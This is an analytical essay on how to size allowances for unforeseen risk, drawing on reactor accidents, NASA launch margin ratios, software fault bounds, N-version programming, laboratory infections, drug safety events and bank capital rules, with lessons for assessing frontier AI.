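The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first modern full-scope probabilistic risk assessment. It put the chance of a core melt in an American commercial reactor at 1 in 20,000 a year. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, or 4 times the predicted rate.

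The first two accidents happened within roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years, or about one per 2,000. On this basis, Benjamin and colleagues say the total risk at the time of the Reactor Safety Study was 4 to 10 times what the study predicted.

With only three accidents, luck could account for much of this. If the prediction was exactly right, 0.75 accidents would be expected over 15,080 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. A 95% confidence interval for the factor of 4 runs from about 0.8 to 12. The factor of 10 is biased upwards if the count of 4,000 reactor-years stops at Chernobyl, because the accident then determines where the period ends. The usual correction leaves out that last accident, which lowers the factor to 5. These counts also do not establish that reactors became safer, because even at a constant accident rate, at least two of the three accidents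 would fall in the first 4,000 reactor-years about one time in six.

The factor also depends on how an accident is defined. The study counts the three melts at Fukushima as one because a single event started them all. Counting them separately gives five melts and a factor of 6.6. An assessor estimating how often emergencies will occur should count Fukushima once. An assessor estimating how many cores will be lost should count all three melts, but can't then treat the losses as independent.

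With this many years of reactor operation, each additional meltdown adds 1.3 to the factor. Counting military and research reactors would add several meltdowns, including the 1961 meltdown of SL-1, a small US Army reactor. It would also add years of operation, and the Reactor Safety Study made no prediction for those reactors. Strictly, it made none for Soviet or Japanese reactors either, so Three Mile Island is the only one of the three accidents that the original prediction covered, and one accident is not enough to estimate a factor.

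Benjamin and colleagues also sorted the accidents by cause and counted only Fukushima as a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room's diagnostic equipment was inadequate, which the Reactor Safety Study had not considered when it estimated the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, operators took wrong actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover. That leaves one accident from known causes in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted 1 in 20,000. On this evidence, the analysts were about right on the scenarios they had included but missed others that caused more of the accidents.

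Sorting the accidents this way gives another margin ratio. Two were unforeseen and one was foreseen, a ratio of 2, whereas comparing all three with the prediction gives 3, and the early years give 9. According to the study, some people think Fukushima was an underrated risk too. If so, none of the three accidents came from a properly estimated risk, and the ratio of unforeseen to foreseen accidents can't be calculated.

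### The table of margin ratios

The study turns these histories into a table of suggested ratios for a system that has not yet operated. The table's conditions concern the system's design, the time pressure on the project, and its managers' priorities and style. "New technology" below includes new ways of combining existing technology and scaling it beyond what engineers understand. "Tight coupling" means that parts depend on one another so closely that a failure in one can quickly spread.

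| Margin ratio | Conditions | Record behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; no significant new technology or tight coupling | Delta, first 75 flights |
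| About 2 | At least moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management; new technology or tight coupling (as printed) | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure; new technology or tight coupling; but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if it had already had the improvements made after Columbia |
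| About 4 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management; new technology or tight coupling | Shuttle, first 75 flights; reactors and human error, "anecdotally" |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management; technology well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz/Molniya, first 75 flights |

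The Atlas row seems to be missing a "not". It describes a hurried, hierarchical project "but with a design philosophy that does involve significantly new technology", and the "but" makes sense only if the design did *not* involve new technology. With the "not" restored, the middle rows of the table give 1 to a project with neither organisational problems nor a novel design, 2 to a project with one of the two, and 4 to a project with both. As printed, the Atlas row differs from the row for 4 mainly in having "moderate" instead of "significant" time pressure.

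The same wording appears in NASA's handbook and in the version that Benjamin and colleagues (2014) presented at a conference, so it went unchanged through several rounds of editing. It also has some support elsewhere in the study, which describes Atlas as a rocket "derived from scratch". The printed table gives a ratio of 2 for a novel system built under moderate pressure, with cost and safety given equal priority. On the corrected reading, no row describes that system exactly, and the nearest row has a ratio of 4.

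In the handbook's example, a limit of 0.01 and a ratio of 4 leave 0.002 for the known risk. The handbook describes the resulting margin as a best estimate of the unforeseen risk, in contrast to NASA's cost and schedule reserves, which NASA aims to make large enough to be 70% confident they will suffice. An assessor who wants similar confidence in the allowance would have to add to the figure in the table.

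Benjamin and colleagues also argue that the allowance can shrink along with the known risk, because many repairs protect against more than the fault that prompted them. After the Columbia accident, NASA began to photograph the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and those photographs could also reveal damage from small meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the argument fails for a repair aimed at only one scenario. An assessor could therefore reduce the allowance only after a repair that protects against several.

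The supporting evidence from other fields is looser. Early failure rates were up to 12 times mature rates for hydro-mechanical devices and up to 6 times for some US Army systems. The study divides both figures by 2 to remove the effect of ordinary technological progress, a correction taken from the Shuttle, and gets factors of 6 and 3. It also cites a method for assessing human error in which a constant shortage of time multiplies the error rate by 5. That supports the idea that hurried projects are more dangerous, but it doesn't imply that total risk also rises fivefold. The study notes that Apollo, the Shuttle and two space telescopes cost 3 to 4.6 times their original estimates, and suggests that the same optimism may affect estimates of safety.

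### Ratios fitted after the fact

The table lists more conditions than it has histories to support them. Its rows for new systems are based mainly on four launch programmes, one of which appears twice, the second time as a hypothetical version with better safety. Time pressure, priorities, management style and novelty all vary between the four, so their effects cannot be separated with these data. Benjamin and colleagues knew each programme's record when they described its conditions, and did not test the table on a system they had not used to build it.

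The published ratios are also open to interpretation. According to the study, Delta's total and known risks were about equal at the start, which implies a ratio near 0, but the table gives 1. The handbook's text describes Atlas's ratio as about the same as the Shuttle's, but its table gives 2 for Atlas and 4 for the Shuttle. In the handbook, NASA presents the exercise as an illustration of "a method and manner of thinking" and says other readings of the data may be equally valid.

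Judging an organisation after its accident is especially risky. Williams, Ross and Nieberding (2018), in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, tried to predict launch failures from human causes such as poor testing, rushed schedules and weak management. They scored 21 failures among 359 cases and gave the other 338 a zero without reviewing their flight reports. NASA safety staff objected that successful missions may have had the same problems. They added that 21 failures were too few, that the scores implied false precision, and that decisions that look poor in hindsight often seemed correct at the time. The first and last objections also apply to the table of margin ratios. If many hurried, hierarchical projects turned out well, a table based on a few famous programmes will overstate how much those conditions matter.

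For these reasons, the table is better evidence for a range of values than for the value in any single row. In new systems, unforeseen risk was often at least as large as known risk, and sometimes several times larger. There is much less evidence that a particular mix of schedule pressure and management style calls for a factor of 4 instead of 2.

### The condition that the known risk be well estimated

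According to a note above the table, the ratios apply only if the known risk is consistent with results from similar systems that have long operating experience and full-scope PRAs. They do not apply to estimates from a limited-scope PRA, or from any other method known to leave out potentially important sources of risk. The 2014 conference version of the table lacked this note.

The Titan IV rocket's published design reliability implied a 0.25% chance of failure, excluding the upper stage. The rocket failed in 2 of 39 missions, or 5.1%, about 20 times the predicted rate. With the Centaur upper stage, the predicted rate was 1.5%, but 2 of 16 missions failed, or 12.5%, just over 8 times as many as predicted. Adding a margin of four times the predicted risk would have raised the first prediction to only 1.25%.

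Guarro attributes the gap between predicted and actual losses to the causes of failure that the predictions leave out. The usual industry model combines handbook failure rates for individual parts, so it covers random breakdowns of sound components but not mistakes in design, fabrication or assembly. In the American launches that Guarro reviewed, from 1957 to early 2011, random part failures caused none of the mission failures whose causes are known.

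The right allowance therefore depends on the quality of the underlying estimate. The same rocket could have a ratio of 4 if the estimate came from a thorough PRA and 19 if it came from a parts count. Frontier AI does not yet appear to meet either half of the table's condition, so a developer who used the ratio of 4 alone would be applying it outside its stated range and would probably allow too little for unforeseen risk.

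### Building a failure rate from other rockets' flights

A later NASA method estimates the risk of a new rocket's first flight directly from the first flights of other rockets, without multiplying. Cross and Vesely (2018) describe it in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. They start from the observation that PRAs describe mature rockets and miss much of what goes wrong on early flights. According to their slides, the work began with a test rocket, Ares I-X, and a joint group of the Federal Aviation Administration, the Air Force and NASA that dealt with safety around launch sites.

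Cross and Vesely looked at the first two flights of new rockets since 1980, counting only developers that already had at least five successful launches. There were 15 failures in 151 flights, about 1 in 10, with a 90% confidence range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. This is well below the 28% in the earlier study, which goes back to the 1950s and includes first-time builders. Cross and Vesely also count a major modification, such as a new engine or upper stage, as a new rocket. The choice of reference class alone therefore changes the borrowed rate by almost a factor of 3, before any adjustment for the particular rocket.

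The next step adjusts for the design. Cross and Vesely calculate a failure rate for each kind of component over those early flights, for example 2 failures in 203 first-stage liquid engines and 3 in 148 upper-stage liquid engines. They then assemble a hypothetical rocket with two stages, three first-stage engines, two solid motors and two upper-stage engines. If component group $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, and any such failure loses the mission, the total is

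$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i).$$

For this rocket $P$ is 13.4%, higher than the average because it has more engines than most.

An assessor can then give credit for proven parts. In the example, the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering equipment have flown on other rockets, so Cross and Vesely treat each as if it had already made five flights. This lowers the total to about 9%. They give no credit for the new first-stage engines, the separation systems or the unique software.

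The size of the credit is the weakest part of the method. For the whole rocket, the estimate falls from 13.4% to 7.0% after one successful flight, 2.4% after five and 1.3% after ten. These numbers match the credibility formula with $k$ at about 1.1, so the whole borrowed record counts about as much as one flight. By the same formula, a failure on the first flight would raise the estimate to 55%.

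The earlier study's halving rule would leave the risk at about 11% after ten flights, more than eight times Cross and Vesely's 1.3%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Cross and Vesely assume ten successes in a row, while the halving curve averages over successes and failures. Still, 1.3% looks optimistic next to the 6.5% error rate that Go and colleagues found across American launches, even though their count includes new rockets and some missions that partly succeeded. Cross and Vesely would also let an assessor count an excellent quality programme as up to ten flights before the rocket has flown, which could cut the estimate tenfold based on a judgement about the developer. They do warn that new technology may fail in ways no earlier rocket has, and that assessors should allow for this when giving credit.

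To connect the early-flight estimate $p_e$ with a PRA estimate $p_0$ for the mature rocket, they use a weighted average:

$$p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,p_e.$$

The weight $f$ is 1 for an untried component and falls towards 0 as it matures. Upper-stage engines with five flights of credit have an $f$ of 0.12. If their early-flight failure rate is 2% and a PRA puts the mature rate at 0.2%, the blended rate is about 0.4%. A ratio would cut the allowance in proportion when engineers lower the PRA estimate, but this method does not. For an untried component, a lower PRA estimate leaves the blended rate unchanged until there is a reason to reduce $f$.

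It is less clear how far NASA's programmes have adopted either approach. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) explains that NASA's limits on crew risk are meant to cover a system's actual risk, but that the limits did not specify how to account for scenarios missing from the analysis. At the time, NASA was still investigating how to set a margin. The first volume of its *System Safety Handbook* calls for programmes to hold one, and the second offers the table as guidance. Cross and Vesely name the Space Launch System as the kind of rocket that needs an early-flight correction, but their worked example is hypothetical. None of these documents names a programme that had to meet a stricter limit on known risk because NASA had reserved part of the total for unforeseen risk.

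## Software faults, laboratory accidents and drug harms

Engineers had forecast the risk of some rockets and reactors, so NASA could compare those forecasts with the accidents that followed. Most records of software faults, laboratory infections and drug harms don't include a forecast, so analysts can't use them to measure how far assessors underestimate risk. They can still use them to estimate a failure rate, an upper bound on one, or the share of products later found to have a serious problem. These estimates depend heavily on what the analyst counts as a failure and what they divide the count by.

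### Faults that take thousands of years to appear

Many organisations count software faults, but most fault data include neither the number of users nor any other measure of use, as Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?*. Buyers can't easily get the missing information themselves. SaRS's *Software Reliability Evaluation*, a chapter of a reliability manual, reports that very few commercial contractors will give potential users their failure data.

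One exception is Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software, *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*. IBM charged customers by machine usage, so Adams could relate failures to time in service. For nine products, he estimated how often each fault would cause a problem on a single machine. About a third would do so once in roughly 5,000 years, and only about 2% would do so at least once every five years.

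A fault that causes a failure once every five years on average produces a thousand times as many failures as one that does so every 5,000 years, so the number of faults is a poor guide to how often a product fails. A product with 300 of the 5,000-year faults would fail about once in 17 years on one machine, less often than a product with a single five-year fault. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which users found early in a product's life. For most faults found later, he thought customers were better off waiting until they had trouble before installing a fix, partly because a fix can introduce a new fault.

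A fault that shows up once in 5,000 years on one machine shows up about once a year across 5,000 machines and nearly three times a day across five million. The vendor therefore has to deal with a fault that any one customer could ignore. A developer whose AI model runs for millions of people is in the vendor's position, and its allowance for unforeseen risk will look much smaller if calculated per user than if calculated for the whole deployment.

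### A worst-case bound from the number of faults

An analyst who knows roughly how many faults a program started with can bound its failure rate, even without knowing how often each fault causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, start from the fact that programmers soon find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures. A fault that almost never causes a failure may survive for a long time, but it does little damage. The faults that matter most after a given period of use are therefore those with intermediate failure rates.

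Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and the programmers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives $t$ hours of use is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives a maximum at $\lambda = 1/t$, where the contribution is $1/(et)$. No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate. If the program began with $N$ faults, its expected failure rate after $t$ hours is therefore at most

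$$\frac{N}{et}.$$

For 10 faults and 1,000 hours, the bound is $10/(2.718 \times 1{,}000)$, or about 0.0037 failures an hour (one every 272 hours). The program reaches the bound only if all ten faults have a rate of 1 in 1,000 hours. If each had a rate of 1 in 100 hours, use would almost certainly have exposed them all. If each had a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, nearly all would remain, but together they would cause only about 0.0001 failures an hour, about 1/37 of the bound.

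Real faults have a range of rates, as Adams found, so the bound is usually too high. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the bound overstates the failure rate by a factor of about 4. They expect the factor to stay below 10 for most realistic software. They obtain a less pessimistic bound in a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution, which is bell-shaped on that scale.

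Bishop and Bloomfield also compared the bound with failure records from an experiment and from commercial systems, including telephone exchanges. The bound held reasonably well in the long run. The exchanges sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the predicted minimum, but became less reliable again when engineers installed them at new sites. Bishop and Bloomfield based $N$ on the number of faults eventually found, which they increased by half for the commercial systems. The comparison therefore tests the formula but does not show whether anyone could have estimated $N$ when the software was new.

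The derivation assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, that programmers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that fixing one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if it takes $d$ failures to diagnose each fault, the bound becomes $Nd/(et)$, so a team that needs five failures has to multiply its bound by five. They also show that if users start doing something new with the software, the faults in that part of the program have had no chance to cause failures and be fixed, and the failure rate can jump until the new use has built up its own record.

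An assessor could estimate $N$ from other software, for example from the usual number of faults per thousand lines of code. This could work for the ordinary programs around an AI model, such as the code that checks an agent's permissions, but it works poorly for the model itself. Nobody has a comparable way to count the faults in a neural network, and retraining a model to remove one bad behaviour can change others, which violates the third assumption.

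### Failure rates too low to test

The bound also falls slowly, because halving it takes twice as much use. Lowering the bound for ten faults to a billionth of a failure an hour would take 3.7 billion hours of use, or about 420,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* describes a similar requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, and notes that this figure excludes software faults.

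Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why testing cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. Their example is a flight system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a 10-hour flight, or once in 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

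Extrapolating from the faults already fixed doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli studied an experimental program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive faults. A line fitted to the logarithms of those figures would reach the required rate after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running. This estimate also assumes that the line holds far beyond the data. For five other programs, the corresponding time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

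They allow one exception, for a program that rarely receives input. If it receives only one input a day in service, and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard takes about 16 months. An AI system that approves one industrial shutdown a day might seem to qualify, but the testers would also need to know the correct answer for every input and draw the inputs from the conditions the system will face.

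This argument limits how small an allowance can be. By the rule of three, a million test runs without a failure support an upper bound of about 3 in a million per run. If a developer claims a rate of 1 in a billion, nearly all the justification for going below that bound has to come from something other than the test record, such as a mathematical proof or an argument that a failure would require several safeguards to fail together.

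The last argument is powerful if the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider a system that runs three versions of a program, each wrong on one input in a million, and follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, at least two are wrong on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the versions could fail together as often as once in 100 hours.

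Butler and Finelli also show why testing can't settle whether the versions of a very reliable system fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers would probably see no joint failure in a century of testing, and might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then calculate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low.

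### Programs that share mistakes

Less reliable programs produce enough joint failures to measure. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

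Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so contact between the students doesn't explain the excess. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the vertex at one end or in the middle. The most experienced programmer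 of real-time systems also made several of the shared mistakes.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result applies to one small problem and may not extend to others. They say it shows only that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that the method is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Agents from several companies, running 23 models in all, wrote programs to the 1986 specification in three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

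Programs written in different languages and by different companies still had overlapping failures. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them, which is a different circle for some triangles.

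Voting still reduced failures from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a trio would have failed only about 0.3 times on average. Voting removed only the mistakes that programs did not share. The worst trios failed on 419 tests, and the trios that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, so nearly all of them must have had the same problem.

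An assessor who wants to borrow a correction for shared mistakes can get very different numbers from this experiment. The factor is 3.7 for joint failures among all 48 programs, 155 for joint failures among the 13 programs written in Pascal, and about 400 when the trios are compared with what independence would predict. The first factor is low partly because one bad program failed 10,469 times. Its failures would have coincided with the others' about 85 times by chance, which inflates the expected count. The trios are the closest match for a developer who wants to know how much protection it gets from having other models check a model's work, and they suggest a much larger correction than the factor of 3.7.

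Measured failure rates depend on the test inputs. Ron and colleagues drew their test data from a uniform distribution. A later post on Shape of Code reports that other distributions raised the failure rate almost fourfold in some cases, while changing the random seed altered the number of detected faults by only 10% to 20%. A rate measured on one mix of inputs may therefore be several times too low for another, even for the same program.

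### One update on millions of machines

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its Falcon software. The file crashed Windows machines, many of which had to be repaired by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had hit 8.5 million machines by then. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included some at airlines, hospitals and banks.

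CrowdStrike published a root-cause analysis that August. The file relied on 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory outside the list. Earlier files of the same type had accepted any value for the last input, so the mismatch had caused no harm for more than four months. The tool that checked new files also assumed 21 inputs. Releasing such files in stages would have limited the damage to the first group of customers, but CrowdStrike did not do this.

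The faulty update that crashed 8.5 million machines can be counted as one failure or as 8.5 million, depending on the question, as with the three meltdowns at Fukushima. It counts as one failure when estimating the chance that the next update is faulty, and the exposure is the number of updates. When estimating how many customers will need help, each crash counts as a failure and the exposure is the number of machines. However, the rate per machine does not show whether the crashes happened one at a time or all on one morning.

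A developer that updates an AI model for all its users at once should use the failure rate per update from other software and estimate the size of the loss from the number of users. The CrowdStrike outage gives an idea of the size, but it can't be used to estimate the rate because it is a single event, chosen for its severity. Estimating the rate would require a record that also includes all the updates vendors released without trouble.

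### Laboratory infections and the risk of a pandemic

In a dispute over influenza research, two experts started from records of laboratory accidents and reached very different conclusions. In 2012, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared a laboratory worker could catch such a virus and start a pandemic.

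In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that a laboratory working on such pathogens would cause a pandemic. From American reports for 2004 to 2010, they counted four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Using models of how outbreaks grow, they put the chance that one infected worker would start widespread transmission at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gave each laboratory a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance a year of causing a pandemic. Allowing for how deadly the virus might be, they estimated an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

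Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), calculating that an infection followed by onward transmission would happen in his own laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. The pandemic risk Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated for a typical laboratory was between 3 million and 33 million times higher.

The two sides disagreed first about the reference class. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average for many laboratories, whereas Fouchier considered that average irrelevant to a facility with stronger containment, trained staff and a single kind of virus. None of the reported American infections involved a virus, which supports his objection, but only weakly. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, zero infections would give an upper bound of about 0.15% a year by the rule of three, not far below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby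 used. A different reference class could justify a somewhat lower rate, perhaps even one ten times lower for an unusually careful laboratory, but not one close to a million times lower.

Most of the difference came from the credit Fouchier gave to safeguards. His laboratory had special containment equipment, and its workers had vaccines, antiviral drugs and quarantine arrangements. Six safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold would cut it a millionfold if they failed independently, but a single mistake can defeat several at once. In 2014, a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contaminated a milder bird-flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. The staff there didn't know what they had received, so they wouldn't have known to take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine if they were exposed.

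Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought a worker infected with a transmissible virus had a substantial chance of starting an outbreak. Fouchier thought onward transmission was very unlikely, partly because of the measures his laboratory would take after an exposure. Past records could not settle the disagreement because nobody had yet caught one of these modified viruses in a laboratory.

Fouchier's figure is much harder to defend. No laboratory record can support a rate of once in 33 billion years, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave, so the figure depends almost entirely on safeguards being independent. The estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby is also uncertain, but its range is still usable for planning. Four infections are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5% a year, and uncertainty about the chance of an outbreak adds another factor of 12.

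Laboratory records can supply a rate for the first step, an accidental breach of containment. Someone assessing AI could use it as a rough guide to how often trained people working under strict rules breach containment, if they can decide what in AI corresponds to a laboratory-year. The rates for the remaining steps, from the breach to a disaster, have to come from a model of the particular system.

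### New drugs after approval

Drugs go through more testing before release than almost any other product, so the harms that appear afterwards show what careful testing misses. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017), by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and the regulator's public safety communications. It found 123 such events, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%).

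Drug trials unavoidably miss some harms because far fewer people take a drug in trials than take it later. If a drug seriously harms 1 in 10,000 people and 3,000 people take it in trials, there is a 74% chance that the trials will include no case of that harm. If a million people then take it, about 100 will be seriously harmed. Trials also tend to leave out people who are very ill or take many other medicines, so later patients may be at higher risk.

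The 32% figure depends on what counts as a safety event. Only three of the drugs, or 1.4%, were withdrawn. Nearly half of the 123 events were safety communications, in which the regulator can tell doctors to watch for a problem without restricting the drug. Some events may also involve dangers that the regulator knew about at approval and later judged more serious. But the count leaves out harms that nobody traced to a drug.

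Drugs that received accelerated approval, often based on an indirect sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, also had about twice the rate of later safety events. So did drugs that the regulator approved close to its legal deadline. As with hurried rocket programmes, this doesn't prove that haste caused the problems, since drugs for serious diseases may be both more urgent and more dangerous. But the drug study compares 222 products, many more than the handful of programmes that NASA's table is based on.

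An AI developer that applied the drug record to its own models would expect about one in three to need a serious new warning or restriction after release, even after thorough testing, and about one in 70 to need withdrawing. It could use those shares to decide how many staff to keep for monitoring and repairs, but could not add them to an estimated probability of a particular harm, because they don't measure how many people were harmed or how badly.

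The shares also need to be stated for a specific period. Among drugs that had a safety event, the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Developers often replace an AI model much sooner than that, so a model could be retired with a clean record before a slower harm had time to appear.

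## Banks: shared loss data and failed credit ratings

Under the Basel II rules of 2004, large banks could base part of their capital (the money a bank holds to absorb losses) on other banks' losses as well as their own. Credit-rating agencies similarly used the record of corporate bonds to rate securities made from mortgages, and many of those ratings failed badly. Unlike most software, laboratory and drug records, financial records often include forecasts made before the losses occurred.

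### Capital for a 1-in-1,000-year loss

Basel II, a set of international banking standards from the Basel Committee of central banks and supervisors, made banks hold capital for operational risk. *V. Operational Risk*, Better Regulation's copy of the rules, defines this as the risk of loss from failed or inadequate processes, people and systems, or from external events. It covers fraud, computer failures and fines, but not bad strategy or a damaged reputation. Under the most sophisticated of three methods for calculating the capital, a bank built its own model to estimate the annual loss it would exceed only once in 1,000 years.

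No bank has 1,000 years of records, so the rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) required banks to use four inputs: their own losses, relevant losses from other banks, scenarios, and factors describing their business and controls. Banks could see from their own records how often ordinary errors and frauds happened, and from other banks' losses how bad rare ones could be. American rules also require a systematic and verifiable way of weighting the four inputs, according to the FDIC (2024), a US banking regulator.

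Suppose a bank has ten losses a year above $1 million, and their sizes follow a Pareto distribution. With a tail index of 1.5, the single loss it should expect to exceed once in 1,000 years is about $460 million. With an index of 1.2, it is about $2.2 billion. Ten years of the bank's records would contain about 100 losses, and an index estimated from them would have a margin of error of about 20% either way, so the bank could not tell an index of 1.2 from one of 1.5. Pooling the records of twenty such banks would reduce the margin to about 4%, but only if all twenty have the same index.

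The bank must also adjust outside losses for size. One simple method multiplies each loss by a power of the two banks' relative revenue:

$$\text{scaled loss} = \text{outside loss} \times \left(\frac{\text{own revenue}}{\text{other bank's revenue}}\right)^{a}.$$

If a bank adds a $100 million loss from a bank sixteen times its size to its own data, scaling the loss by relative size with an exponent of 1 reduces it to about $6 million. An exponent of 0.25 reduces it only to $50 million, and an exponent of 0 leaves it unchanged. An AI developer would also have to choose an exponent when using a loss from a company with many more users.

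Some banks avoided putting outside losses directly into their capital calculations. According to Snyman, FirstRand, a South African bank, calculated its capital from its own losses and from scenarios, and used its other tools, including outside losses, only to inform the scenarios. Snyman says that outside losses could enter the calculation directly, but only after extensive work on how to select and scale them. An expert who raises a scenario estimate after reading about a rival's $100 million fraud is still using an outside loss, and people outside the bank will find it harder to check how the expert scaled it.

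The Basel Committee collected data on how banks used the four inputs. BIS's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* describes this as the first international effort to cover all of them. In December 2017 the committee decided to replace banks' own models with a standard formula, having complained that the models were complex and that banks' different modelling choices made their results hard to compare. The formula is

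$$\text{capital} = B \times \ln\!\left(e - 1 + \left(\frac{L}{B}\right)^{0.8}\right),$$

where $B$ is a charge based on the bank's income and $L$ is 15 times its average annual operational loss over ten years. If $L$ equals $B$, the capital is simply $B$. A bank with no losses gets a reduction of 46%, and one with $L$ at twice $B$ pays 24% more. National regulators may also ignore $L$ and charge every bank $B$. Other banks' losses no longer enter a bank's calculation directly, though the committee relied on data from many banks when it set the percentages behind $B$.

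The change does not show that pooled losses gave wrong answers. An estimate of a 1-in-1,000-year loss is almost impossible to check, because even 1,000 independent years of bank records have a 37% chance of containing no year with losses above the true level. Two banks could use the same pool to defend very different figures, and supervisors could not tell which was closer. An assessor who uses other technologies' losses to estimate an AI catastrophe of similar rarity would have the same difficulty.

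### Raising the allowance when forecasts fail

Trading losses are much easier to check because banks measure them every day. A bank's *value at risk* is a forecast of the loss that it will exceed on only 1% of trading days. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) required supervisors to count the days in the last 250 on which a bank lost more than it had forecast. An accurate model would average 2.5 of these days, called *exceptions*. The bank had to hold capital equal to a multiple of its value at risk, and the multiplier rose with the number of exceptions. The last column below is for a model that has exceptions twice as often as it should.

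| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many, accurate model | Chance of at least this many, exceptions twice as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | | |
| 5 | 3.40 | 10.8% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 4.1% | 38.4% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.4% | 23.6% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 6.6% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

This gives numerical feedback on a model's failures, but it is slow to detect errors. A model that has twice as many exceptions as it should still has a 44% chance of avoiding any increase. A lower threshold would catch more bad models but penalise more good ones. The committee therefore left supervisors some discretion between five and nine exceptions, and put the burden on the bank to show that its model was sound. At ten or more, the increase was meant to be automatic.

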